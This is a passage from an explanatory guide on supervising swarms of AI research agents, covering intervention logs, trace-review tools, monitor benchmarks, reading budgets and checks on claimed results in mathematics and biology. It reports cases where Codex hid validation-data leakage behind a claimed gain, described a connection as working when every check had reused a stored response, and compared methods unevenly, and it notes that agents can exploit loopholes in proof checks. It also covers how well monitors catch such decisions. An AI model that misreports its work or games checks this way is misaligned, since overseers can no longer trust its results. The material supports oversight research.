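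The researcher sent 178 steering messages with a median length of ten words. Gaps of more than six hours between messages made up 74% of the agents' running time. During the longest gap, about 21 hours, the agents combined four refinements into an entry that set a new best.

The researcher's most valuable message seems to have been an observation, made on the fifth day, that one of the six parts of the official score had been zero for every entry. Any error above a threshold scored zero, so the agents couldn't tell whether a change had made the error smaller. Once the system tracked the raw error as well, it made the largest single gain of the campaign, 0.045.

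Wang and colleagues conclude that interpreting results helped more than proposing methods. That is probably right, but the team's later entries all used a component that came from the researcher's suggestion to try generative models, so it is hard to tell how much each kind of help contributed. A more specific suggestion was to use a particular published method, which passed every local test but then lowered the official score.

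Requiring approval also slowed progress. Early on, the researcher had to approve every official entry, and the agents held candidates back until one looked clearly better. A week passed with one official result and no new best.

The researcher never had to repeat rules that the system could check, such as where to store files. But the researcher asked the agents 14 times to use idle GPUs, including four times after the system had built a job queue for that purpose, and about 13 times to keep exploring after a local success. A person directing agents can therefore state checkable rules once in the brief, but should expect to repeat judgments about where to direct effort.

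### A checkpoint routine

For the run on admitting ignorance, three checkpoints would probably be enough. The first comes when the agents have reproduced the drop or used the 50 GPU-hours allowed for it. The second comes halfway through the budget, and the third before the agents use the 200 GPU-hours reserved for repeating the main result. Alarms can cover events that can't wait for a checkpoint, such as an attempt to leave the sandbox or a sudden jump in spending.

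To check a run while it is under way, the person first writes down what they expect to see, then compares what the agents planned at the last checkpoint with the experiments they ran. They count how many recent experiments are variations on the same idea. They also look for numbers that never change or that match suspiciously across conditions, and read the raw output of one experiment chosen at random. They do not open the final test during the run.

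Stopping the affected work at once is justified if a measurement is broken or if the agents have breached their limits or misread the question. A change of direction needs a better reason than one disappointing experiment. Good reasons include a long series of similar attempts with almost no gain, a solid result that makes another direction more promising, or new conditions that cast doubt on earlier conclusions. It's usually better to point out the problem or widen the agents' options than to prescribe a method. If the budget allows, the person directing the run can change one thing at a time and leave some agents' instructions unchanged for comparison.

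**How to log it.** *MatHarness* (2026), a system for materials research, records human input in the same trace as the agents' work. It sorts the input into categories, such as clarifying a scientific point, changing the goal, ruling out a method or ending the work. *PACE-SIMS* sends human instructions through the same channel as the agent's own changes, so that nobody adjusts the instrument behind the system's back. A log entry for the weekend run might read:

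> By 10 a.m. on Sunday, the run had used 480 GPU-hours. I had expected the agents to test at least three causes, but 14 of the last 16 experiments changed the number of "I don't know" examples in the training data. The best restored four points. I changed the goal for two of the five agents, moving them to the length of answers, and left the other three alone. I will review this at 700 GPU-hours. If those two have found nothing by then, the change was probably a mistake.

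The log should include the times someone checked on the run and changed nothing. People tend to step in when a run is going badly, and some bad stretches end without help. If the log records only interventions, almost any of them can look as though it worked.

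## Reconstructing what the agents did

The log of interventions covers only the times when someone checked on the agents. On Tuesday the agents deliver a two-page report on everything else, written from whatever remains in their notes and working memory. Such a report can reach the wrong conclusion even if every number in it is accurate.

Suppose the agents put 200 unanswerable questions to each model. The old model admits ignorance 80 times and the new one 40 times, so the rate falls from 40% to 20%. But the new model writes longer replies, and 100 of them hit the length limit before reaching an admission or a final answer. If a script discards these as incomplete, the new model's result becomes 40 out of 100, and the report gives 40% for both models. A reader has no reason to doubt that figure without knowing how many replies the script discarded.

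### Decisions that never reach the report

Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers before building Atlas, a tool for reviewing long agent runs. One had discovered by accident that an agent had hard-coded a sample size of 20 where the experiment needed 2,000. Another lost an entire experiment to one wrong if-statement, and caught it only because the result looked suspicious to an expert. A third had confirmed that the agent followed the plan, but later found a coding error that affected the result.

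Sun and colleagues rebuilt five documented problems of this kind, including the unstated choice between accuracy and recall, as small research tasks and gave them to Codex. In another of the tasks, Codex tried several ways to train a classifier, and the best version got 90 out of 120 correct, up from 86. That version had trained on 80 extra samples, eight of which were altered copies of the validation data Codex was using to compare versions. Codex reported the improvement without mentioning that validation data had leaked into the training set.

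In a third task, Codex recommended one training algorithm over another after trying 167 settings for the one it recommended and one for the other. In a fourth, it reported that a connection to an outside service worked, although all four checks had reused a stored response. In the last, a backup procedure changed how the experiment used random numbers, so the results were no longer directly comparable with the earlier baseline.

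Sun and colleagues then added a review step that made Codex inspect the code and logs before reporting. With this step, Codex disclosed the problem in all five tasks. But every task contained a known problem, and Codex did each one only once with the review and once without, so these cases can't show how often such a review would help or raise a false alarm.

Simple counts would have exposed several of these failures. The harness can print how many records entered and left each step, how many settings the agents tried for each method, and how many requests reached the outside service. A reader could then see, without reading a trace, that one method had 167 tries and the competing method had one.

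### A map of the paths taken and set aside

Counts don't show why the agents chose one line of research over another. All 12 people Suh and colleagues interviewed had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. They also struggled to combine the many outputs of a run and relate them to their original question. Some had built their own aids. One neuroscientist made a table by hand, with brain areas as rows, task stages as columns, and a verdict on the hypothesis in each cell.

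Atlas displays a run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and opening it shows what the agent did, why, and what it produced. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with a reason for each branch that was closed. A person can also start from a finding and follow links back to the decision and evidence behind it, or rearrange the outputs as a table, a timeline or one of four other views.

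Suh and colleagues tested Atlas with 14 researchers, who each supplied two research goals. An agent worked on each goal for an average of 84 minutes and produced or collected about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items. Each researcher then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a file viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each. Researchers could read the full transcript in both tools, including the paths the agent had set aside.

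| Median rating | Ordinary workspace | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the agent's decisions (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of the outputs (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

All 14 participants preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided. Their ratings of how well they could connect the work to the goal improved less, and five gave both tools the same rating. Three found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary workspace.

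These results show that people felt they understood more. The study relied on their own ratings and didn't test how many errors they could catch, so it doesn't show whether their understanding improved. The interviewees said they delegate more when they can see an agent's decisions, so a display that raised their confidence without improving their understanding would lead them to delegate more than they should.

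Six participants kept using Atlas for about a week. In one encouraging case, a participant had gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

The tree also depends heavily on what the agent writes down. Its instructions required it to name two or three deferred options at certain stages, which probably explains part of the average of 22 deferred options per run. But the agent can list only the choices it notices. If it hard-codes a sample of 20 without noticing that this is a choice, the tree will have no branch for it.

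### Whether another model can find the decisions

A second model can search for choices that the first one failed to mention. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to measure how well such a monitor works in software engineering. It has three tests with 100 examples each.

- **SpecGAP** deletes a few requirements from a task document but leaves the code that implements them. The monitor has to notice what the code settles and the document doesn't, such as how to score an unanswered question. That rule alone can reverse a ranking of models.
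- **SilentSwap** leaves the document alone and changes five behaviours in the code. It might accept answers with a similar meaning where the document requires an exact match. The software's existing tests still pass.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions between programmers and coding agents, cut off just before the programmer objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to find the decision that caused the objection.

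Sun and colleagues compared monitors that read the raw material with monitors that read an organised version of it. A program that uses no language model makes the organised version. For a session, it splits the trace into passages, groups each request with the actions and replies that followed, and then groups those by task. This produces a graph in which every item links back to the original text.

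The evidence hit rate on FeedbackTrace is the easiest score to interpret. For each session, human reviewers settled on one or two passages that prove what the agent decided. The hit rate is the share of the 100 sessions in which the monitor cites at least one of those passages. The eight models scored between 34% and 55% when reading the raw trace, and between 37% and 61% with the graph. Every model improved with the graph, by about six points on average.

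Even the best monitor missed the key passages in 39 of 100 sessions. For the other two tests, Sun and colleagues closely examined three of the models, all using the graph. By one judge's count, each model missed between 258 and 362 of the 484 deleted requirements and failed to locate between 111 and 221 of the 500 changed behaviours.

Without the graph, the average hit rate of those three models fell from 67% on the shortest third of the sessions to 42% on the longest third. Adding the graph raised the rate on the longest third by about 11 points. The median session in that third had about 86,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. A single agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, and a swarm produces many transcripts.

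Better search alone won't fix most of these failures. In every FeedbackTrace failure that Sun and colleagues examined, the monitor had the relevant passages but didn't identify or fully explain the decision. However, they ran all eight models with reasoning off or set low, so the same models might do better at full reasoning effort.

A monitor can also waste a person's time with unnecessary alerts. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues checked whether the monitor could distinguish 50 FeedbackTrace sessions that contained a decision worth raising from 50 that didn't.

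| Monitor | Evidence | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw trace | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Graph | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Raw trace | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Graph | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw trace | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Graph | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly everything by flagging nearly everything, so a person would still have almost everything to check. For GLM-5.3, the graph more than halved the false alarms and slightly raised the share of real decisions the model caught. In practice, that is probably more useful than a six-point gain in the hit rate.

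### Searching many traces and sorting many reports

Some tools let a person ask the same question about many traces at once. Docent, from the AI research organisation Transluce, has a model read a collection of traces and answer questions such as why one agent fails where another succeeds. Transluce used it to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do through a computer's command line. Transluce instructed the model to compare a failed GPT-5.1 run with successful GPT-5 runs on the same tasks, and to analyse whether the GPT-5 runs succeeded because they avoided the failure. The same comparison would be useful in a swarm when two agents test the same hypothesis and get different answers.

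Inspect Scout, from the UK's AI Security Institute, can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel with small programs called scanners. Each scanner looks for one thing, such as a refusal, a failed command, or a sign that the model has recognised a test. Researchers can also write their own scanners, for example to find every place where an agent discarded data.

The evidence that these tools help comes mostly from their developers. The AI Security Institute reports that analysing transcripts has helped it guard against problems that would have undermined its claims about what agents can do. For instance, a software bug can stop an agent from completing a task it could otherwise do, and a pass rate alone won't reveal this. The benefit is believable, but the Institute's report doesn't show how many more problems a person finds with the tool than without it. A scanner also finds only the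 problems that somebody thought to look for.

When a swarm of agents returns a hundred reports, the person first has to decide which to read. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) built charts to help with this choice and tried them on 103 papers by FARS, an automated research system that ran for more than 417 hours. The charts show how an AI reviewer scored the papers, which weaknesses tended to occur together, how topics changed over time, and which papers combined a high score with unusual keywords.

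The charts of weaknesses look the most useful. Someone who sees the same flaw in 30 papers can change the agents' instructions once instead of correcting each paper. Weak baselines, missing related work and limited statistical analysis were more common in low-scoring papers. This pattern may be partly circular, because the scores and the criticisms came from the same automated reviews.

The charts don't help much in deciding which papers to believe. About three-quarters of the scores fell between 5 and 6, so they barely distinguish one paper from another. What Pal and Mueller call impact is just the review score. A reviewer that sees only the finished paper can't tell what data the agents invented or discarded. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the reviews may compound, and that experts haven't yet evaluated the system.

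### What happens when there is too much to review

Software companies already have more AI output than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026 it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

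| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review. They may have approved more without comment partly because they grew complacent about automation, but a lack of time would produce the same numbers.

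The share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. AI review may have caught some of the problems that people used to catch. But He and colleagues point out that the reversal rate doesn't capture hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The result is also less reassuring for research than for software, because faulty code often breaks something that a user will complain about, while a wrong finding can sit in a report for months before anyone relies on it.

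Some companies no longer have people review the code their agents write. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." People at AI laboratories are reading less code too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

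He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as output, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. Someone who directs a swarm of agents can plan their reading time the same way.

### A reading budget

**Illustration.** A team uses 800 agent-hours, as Anthropic's nine agents did on weak-to-strong supervision. Divide the trace into sessions of four hours of one agent's work, which gives 200 sessions. The people whom Suh and colleagues interviewed most often said that they need one to two hours to make sense of a run, so allow 1.5 hours per session. Reading everything would take

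200 × 1.5 = 300 hours

or seven and a half working weeks, for work that took the agents about five days. Suppose the person has one week of 40 hours.

The first sessions to read are the ones that the main conclusion depends on. To find them, the person traces the headline number back through the script, the trained model and the data to the session where each began. They also add any session in which an agent changed the data, the scoring or a definition. Reading eight sessions would take 12 hours.

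Next comes a random sample of the rest. If a share *f* of the sessions has a serious problem, the chance that *n* random sessions include at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues use the same reasoning to plan audits of research teams. At 1.5 hours per session, their figures for a 90% chance of finding at least one problem become:

| Share of sessions with a problem | Sessions to read | Hours |
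|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 13.5 |
| 10% | 22 | 33 |
| 5% | 45 | 67.5 |

A person who can read only nine sessions will probably find a widespread problem, such as a faulty script that many agents copied, but may easily miss a rarer one. If one session in ten has a problem, there's a 39% chance that all nine will look fine.

A monitor reads the remaining 183 sessions. If one in ten contains a decision worth raising, and the monitor does as well as GLM-5.3 did with the graph, it will flag about 10 of the 18 real cases and raise about 26 false alarms. Checking these 36 alerts at 20 minutes each takes 12 hours.

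| Part of the trace | What the person does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 sessions behind the main conclusion | Reads them in full | 12 |
| 9 random sessions from the other 192 | Reads them in full | 13.5 |
| 183 remaining sessions | Checks the monitor's 36 alerts | 12 |
| **Total** | | **37.5** |

About eight real cases will still get through. The monitor should also read the random sample, because any problem that only the person finds there suggests what the monitor is missing elsewhere. If the monitor misses several, the person should be less confident that unflagged sessions are fine and spend more of the week on random sessions. Someone with only 12 hours should read the eight sessions behind the main conclusion and treat the rest of the report as unchecked.

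### A report that is easier to check

The brief can save some of this reading by requiring a report that keeps data apart from interpretation and lists the paths the agents abandoned. For the run on admitting ignorance, it might look like this:

> Each model answered the same 1,200 questions. The old method produced 480 admissions of ignorance (40%), the new method 240 (20%), and the new method without its reward for long answers 408 (34%). The scoring script discarded no replies. The brief didn't say how to handle long replies, so we cut them off at 2,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as no admission. With a limit of 500 tokens, the gain from removing the reward falls from 14 points to 11. The brief asked for three training runs of the larger model, but we have only two because the third crashed. We tested whether the drop in admissions came from too few "I don't know" examples in the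 training data, and ruled this out because the best of 31 experiments restored only four points. We didn't test whether a change in the order of the training data caused the drop. One agent judged it unlikely on Saturday night, and nobody returned to it. Our interpretation is on a separate page. We think the reward for long answers causes most of the drop, but we didn't check whether removing some other reward would have had the same effect.

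The harness should fill in the counts from its logs, since the agents may remember them wrongly. The person can then read the data and write down what they think it means before reading the agents' interpretation.

It is easy to mistake a line of research that an agent merely dropped for one that failed a test. In an example that Suh and colleagues use to explain Atlas, the agent rules out a line of research because the available literature leaves the question underspecified. That may be a sensible reason to work on something else, but it isn't evidence that the idea is wrong.

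Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to test whether people understand the research they are responsible for. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people who directed it to explain, without help from AI, what they did, why, and how it could fail. If they couldn't, any release that depends on the work would have to wait until they could. The proposal is meant for whole laboratories, but a colleague could do a small version in 15 minutes before the next launch. The colleague might ask how many replies the script discarded, which session produced the training data, and why the agents gave up on the second-best explanation. Unlike the ratings in the Atlas study, the answers to these questions can be checked against the trace and found to be wrong.

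## Checking whether the findings are true and new

The people who directed the run could answer all those questions and still be wrong about why the model stopped admitting ignorance. A trace shows what the agents did, but not whether their conclusion holds for other questions and training runs, or whether somebody else had already reached it.

### Six checks, roughly from cheap to expensive

A claim that fails a quick check doesn't need a slower one. The quickest check is to restate the claim to say only what was measured, which takes a few minutes. The agents concluded that the reward for long answers causes most of the drop, but they showed only that removing that reward raised admissions of ignorance by 14 points on their test questions. Conclusions about other rewards, or about why the rise happened, need more evidence.

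Someone then reruns the work on a machine the agents never used, with only the code and data they delivered. This exposes results that depend on a file in one agent's sandbox or on a change that nobody saved. A rerun with the same random seeds should give nearly the same numbers, and reruns with new seeds show how much those numbers vary. But a rerun also repeats any bugs in the original code, so even an exact match doesn't prove that the finding is true.

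The next check is to remove components one by one. The agents removed only the reward for long answers, but removing any one reward might make a model less likely to answer. A person can test this by removing a different reward of similar weight. If admissions again rise by about 14 points, the effect is probably not specific to the reward for long answers. When a method has several parts, two of them may have the same effect, and removing either one alone will change nothing. So it's worth removing some parts in pairs as well.

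Next, the person tests the finding on new data, such as the questions they kept back for the final test. Then a colleague who hasn't seen the original work, or a second swarm running on another company's model, tries to replicate the finding. They get the question and the definitions but not the code or any hint of what the first team found, and they write their own scoring script. Replication can cost as much as the original run, but it's the best protection against a mistake in the measurement, because the earlier checks can all reuse the original script.

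The full search for prior work comes last, because by then the person knows exactly what to search for. A quick search before the replication is still sensible, to avoid using 1,000 GPU-hours to confirm a result that is already in a textbook. The full search should include other names for the same effect, because agents that call it "admitting ignorance" may miss the literature on "abstention".

### What outsiders can check

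People outside the team often can't rerun the research. Ding and colleagues read the papers behind 24 working research systems and recorded what the developers had disclosed. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but random seeds or traces for only 38%. They reported some method of checking novelty for 38%. The sample is small, and the novelty figure is less reliable than the others because two readers agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

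Nine of the systems could use the results of one experiment to choose the next without human input. In seven of them, this loop only repeated runs mechanically. For an eighth, the developers claimed the loop did more but offered no outside check. The only system with external validation inside the loop came before language-model agents.

Ding and colleagues also provide a reporting checklist that links each disclosure to the failure it helps to expose. The items they look for are a good guide to what a person should demand from a swarm:

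| Ask for | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Code | Whether the method in the report is the one that ran |
| Random seeds | Whether the same numbers come back |
| Traces | Whether the agents did the work they describe |
| Rule for selecting results | How many attempts the reported one had to beat |
| Method of checking novelty | Where the agents searched, and so where they didn't |
| Points where people stepped in | How much of the result came from the agents |

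### What a Lean proof guarantees

In mathematics, a program can replace most of these checks. Lean accepts a theorem only if its kernel, the small program that applies the rules of logic, accepts every step of the proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) points out that mathematicians now trust this enough to use Lean as a time stamp. They use a checked proof to claim a theorem before writing an explanation that people can follow.

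How much a pass means depends on how somebody ran the check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. That may sound harsh, but agents that search hard for a pass can find a loophole without anyone intending it. The manual describes four checks of increasing strength:

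| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The theorem's own proof has no gaps | An earlier theorem that it relies on may have one |
| List of axioms | No gaps further back, and no extra assumptions | Code may have slipped a theorem past the kernel |
| lean4checker | The kernel goes through the stored proofs again | Malicious code may change what the statement means |
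| Comparator | The proof matches a statement that a person wrote separately | The person may have written the wrong statement |

Lean can print a short list of the axioms a theorem depends on, which reveals the crudest trick, writing "sorry" in place of a missing step. Lean accepts "sorry" with a warning, but if a theorem depends on such a step, the list includes an extra axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

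With Comparator, a person writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the program checks the agents' proof against it inside a sandbox, so nobody has to read the proof. According to its documentation, Comparator can also run a second, independently written proof-checking kernel, so a bug in one kernel is less likely to let a false proof through. *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* accompanies Levent Alpöge's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A reader has to check only one file, which defines the number of such pairs and states the theorem.

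The main remaining danger is a mistake in that file. In an example from the *Comparator* documentation, the file requires the solver to fill in a blank and prove that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is equivalent to what it filled in. The person expects the solver to fill in "true" or "false", but it can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The program accepts this proof even though it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true.

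Such mistakes matter more now that AI can formalise proofs so quickly. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper in Lean, but AI took 17 hours. The estimate starts from a 2005 rule of 40 hours per textbook page and assumes a page of research takes 20 times as long, so it could be far off, but the difference is still enormous. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) argues that writing a faithful formal statement is now the bottleneck.

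### Which Navier–Stokes question the proof answered

The Navier–Stokes result shows why someone has to read the statement closely. For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f  and  ∇ · u = 0

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure (divided by the density), ν its viscosity and *f* an outside force, such as a propeller might supply. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The prize question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

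OpenAI's agents proved versions C and D of the official problem, in which a flow breaks down and an outside force may act on it. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* gives the exact claims in its description of the Lean code. In version C, for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. Version D is a similar claim about a fluid whose motion repeats in space.

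The formal statement has to require a smooth force. Without that requirement, agents could have proved it in a few lines by picking any incompressible flow that speeds up without limit and defining the force as whatever makes the equations hold. Lean would have accepted the proof. The hard part was to find a flow that breaks down while the force behind it stays smooth.

The agents answered the official version of the problem, which allows an outside force. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts write the problem without that force because they assumed it made no difference. The agents' proof needs the force, so some mathematicians might say the agents found a loophole.

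The unforced version didn't stay open for long. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes a proof that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster produced with heavy use of AI and released in November. They computed an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. This shows that the fluid can break down without any outside force. The proof has its own Lean version.

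Tao ranks three of the November results, all of which Lean accepts, by how well people understand them. The proof for the unforced Euler equations, which Alpöge and Buckmaster wrote with Matei Coiculescu, is readable. The Navier–Stokes paper has a clear strategy but still needs a proper write-up. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis exists only as an enormous Lean file, and mathematicians are still extracting its ideas. Understanding matters when choosing the next problem, because a method nobody understands is hard to reuse.

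A person who reads a formal statement should compare it with the original question word by word, including the definitions it relies on. Testing those definitions on cases with known answers also helps, as does having a separate agent look for a trivial proof. If the agent finds one, the statement is probably wrong.

### Who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes proof

Lean can't show where an idea came from. Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but joined the project in a private capacity, had spent about a year studying fluid equations with smooth outside forces. In August they proved that solutions to the Euler equations with such a force can break down. They used several companies' models, including OpenAI's Codex, and put their drafts into Codex.

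Buckmaster says hardly anybody else was taking this route to the prize problem, so he became suspicious when OpenAI told him it had a proof with a smooth force. By his account, OpenAI first said its model had simply been given the problem statement, but he then learned that a whole team had been working on it and had started after information about his progress reached the company. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions and got no answer. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* also reports his allegation that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck pushed to leave Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge works for a competitor. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and isn't accusing anyone.

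OpenAI agrees that rumours of a breakthrough prompted its effort. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that it offered the pair a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. It accepts that they were first with the forced Euler result, and says the proofs differ significantly. It also says anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. According to Live Science, OpenAI says Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months couldn't have influenced the model.

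The available evidence doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI gave the forced and unforced versions to different groups of agents, so the agents could have reached the forced route without a tip. Scientific American reports that their solution to the Euler problem was very different from the pair's, but that their Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method. Both teams also relied on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to build a breakdown by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, but with a rough force. According to Quanta Magazine, the missing step was to make the force smooth, and both teams seem to have managed it. The similarity between their methods could therefore come from this shared source.

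OpenAI's logs could show when the first prompts went out and what the agents read. It would be much harder to show whether a few conversations in a huge body of training data made the agents more likely to produce a particular idea. People who direct swarms can at least record where each question came from, what they had heard about it, and when the work began. People with unpublished ideas may also want to check their settings, since Axios notes that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out.

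### 1,320 proteins and two laboratories

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, but laboratories can test many claims directly. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an Anthropic campaign to design binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target and are used in many drugs and diagnostic tests. Anthropic chose 16 targets and wrote a 16,000-word prompt on how to run such a campaign. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview then worked for 24 to 48 hours at a time. They chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source design tools, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target.

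Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins exactly as the agents had designed them and measured whether they bound to their targets. Anthropic shuffled the order of the designs, and neither firm knew which model had produced a design, how the agents had ranked it, or what the other firm had found. Adaptyv fixed each design to a sensor and let the target flow over it, while Twist attached each design to part of an antibody and tested it at a different range of concentrations.

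The measurements were usable for 15 of the 16 targets. Of the 1,320 designs for those targets, 354 (27%) bound. Of the designs that the agents had ranked first, 49% bound. The two firms' results agreed for 89% of the designs that both had measured.

Anthropic made two decisions after the experiments that could have made the result look better than it was. It excluded the 120 designs for one target because the target clumped together at both firms. Even if all 120 had counted as failures, 25% of the designs would have bound. Anthropic also wrote the rule for combining the firms' results after both had reported, but Adaptyv's own classification gives 336 binders, so the rule made little difference. The data for all 1,320 designs are public, including the failures, so anyone can recompute the labels.

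The campaign also shows why the agents' own scores couldn't have replaced laboratory tests. In those tests, 54 of the 90 designs for VEGF-A, a human growth factor, bound to their target, but none of the 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, did. Yet when Anthropic later rescored all the designs in the same way, the median confidence score was about 0.7 for both targets.

Comparisons with human designers are less certain. Of the agents' 90 designs for a target called RBX1, 28 bound to it, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition. But the competitors worked under different conditions, and the agents had the competition's results on their reading list. Comparing the best designs is fairer, because Adaptyv remade the winning competition entry and measured it alongside the new ones. The winner measured 45 nanomolar, where lower numbers mean stronger binding. Adaptyv gives 25.7 for it in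 the original competition, which shows how much such measurements can shift between experiments. The agents' best design measured 3.9, stronger than either result for the winner.

To check whether the designs were new, Anthropic compared them with every protein chain in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of known structures. For 98% of the designs, no chain matched at 30% sequence identity or more. This is good evidence that the agents didn't copy a published sequence, but it doesn't mean the design method is new. The agents used other people's tools throughout.

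The experiments strongly support the narrow claim that the agents can design new proteins that bind to many targets. Nobody determined the structure of a designed protein attached to its target, so the binding sites are still predictions. Adaptyv points out that binding is only the first step towards a drug, which must also be stable, work in cells and be safe.

Even physical experiments need careful interpretation, because software can misidentify a material that a robot has made. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

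### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

A month later, Anthropic announced a finding that is much harder to assess. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, according to Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (Anthropic, 2026) describes reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) that sit beside repeating stretches of DNA. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

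Anyone with the same databases can check whether the pattern exists, but in early October nobody could say what the enzymes do. A resemblance to CRISPR is a reason to run experiments, but it doesn't show that the system defends bacteria or could edit genes.

The finding's novelty is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that it was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that the team had studied these enzymes for four years and had shared its research with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, according to Hunt. He thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

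Anthropic says its scientists gave the agents only high-level direction. In a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the company also says that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. If that is right, the two groups probably found the same thing independently. Mestre's suggestion is easier to test because the prompts and the log of human messages would show how much guidance the agents received.

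An independent rediscovery would weaken Anthropic's claim to have found something new but strengthen the claim that the pattern is real, since two teams would have found it without seeing each other's work. If information did pass from one team to the other, the overlap is weaker evidence on both points.

A search of published papers could not have found the Copenhagen work, because the team hadn't published it. Before announcing a discovery, it's worth asking a few specialists whether anyone is already working on it. Until then, "we found no earlier publication" is a safer claim than "novel".

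### How many claims to check

A swarm can return far more claims than anyone can replicate, so a person may have to check a sample. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a check on an AI system that analyses data and reads literature for hours at a time. Independent scientists judged about 79% of the sampled statements from its reports accurate. The figure was about 86% for statements based on data analysis and 82% for those based on literature, but only 58% for those that interpreted or combined results. Newer systems may well do better, but interpretation is likely to remain the least accurate part, because it has the weakest checks.

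At an error rate of 21% per statement, a report with 20 statements would contain about four false ones. A paper can fail an audit because of one bad claim among many good ones. This helps explain why most papers failed audits of whole papers, such as Welleck's, while audits of single claims found most claims to be true.

**Worked example.** Suppose a swarm's reports contain 1,000 factual claims. A person picks 60 at random, checks each against the raw evidence and finds no errors. If a share *e* of all the claims is wrong, the chance of such a clean sample is about

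(1 − e)⁶⁰

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *e* gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

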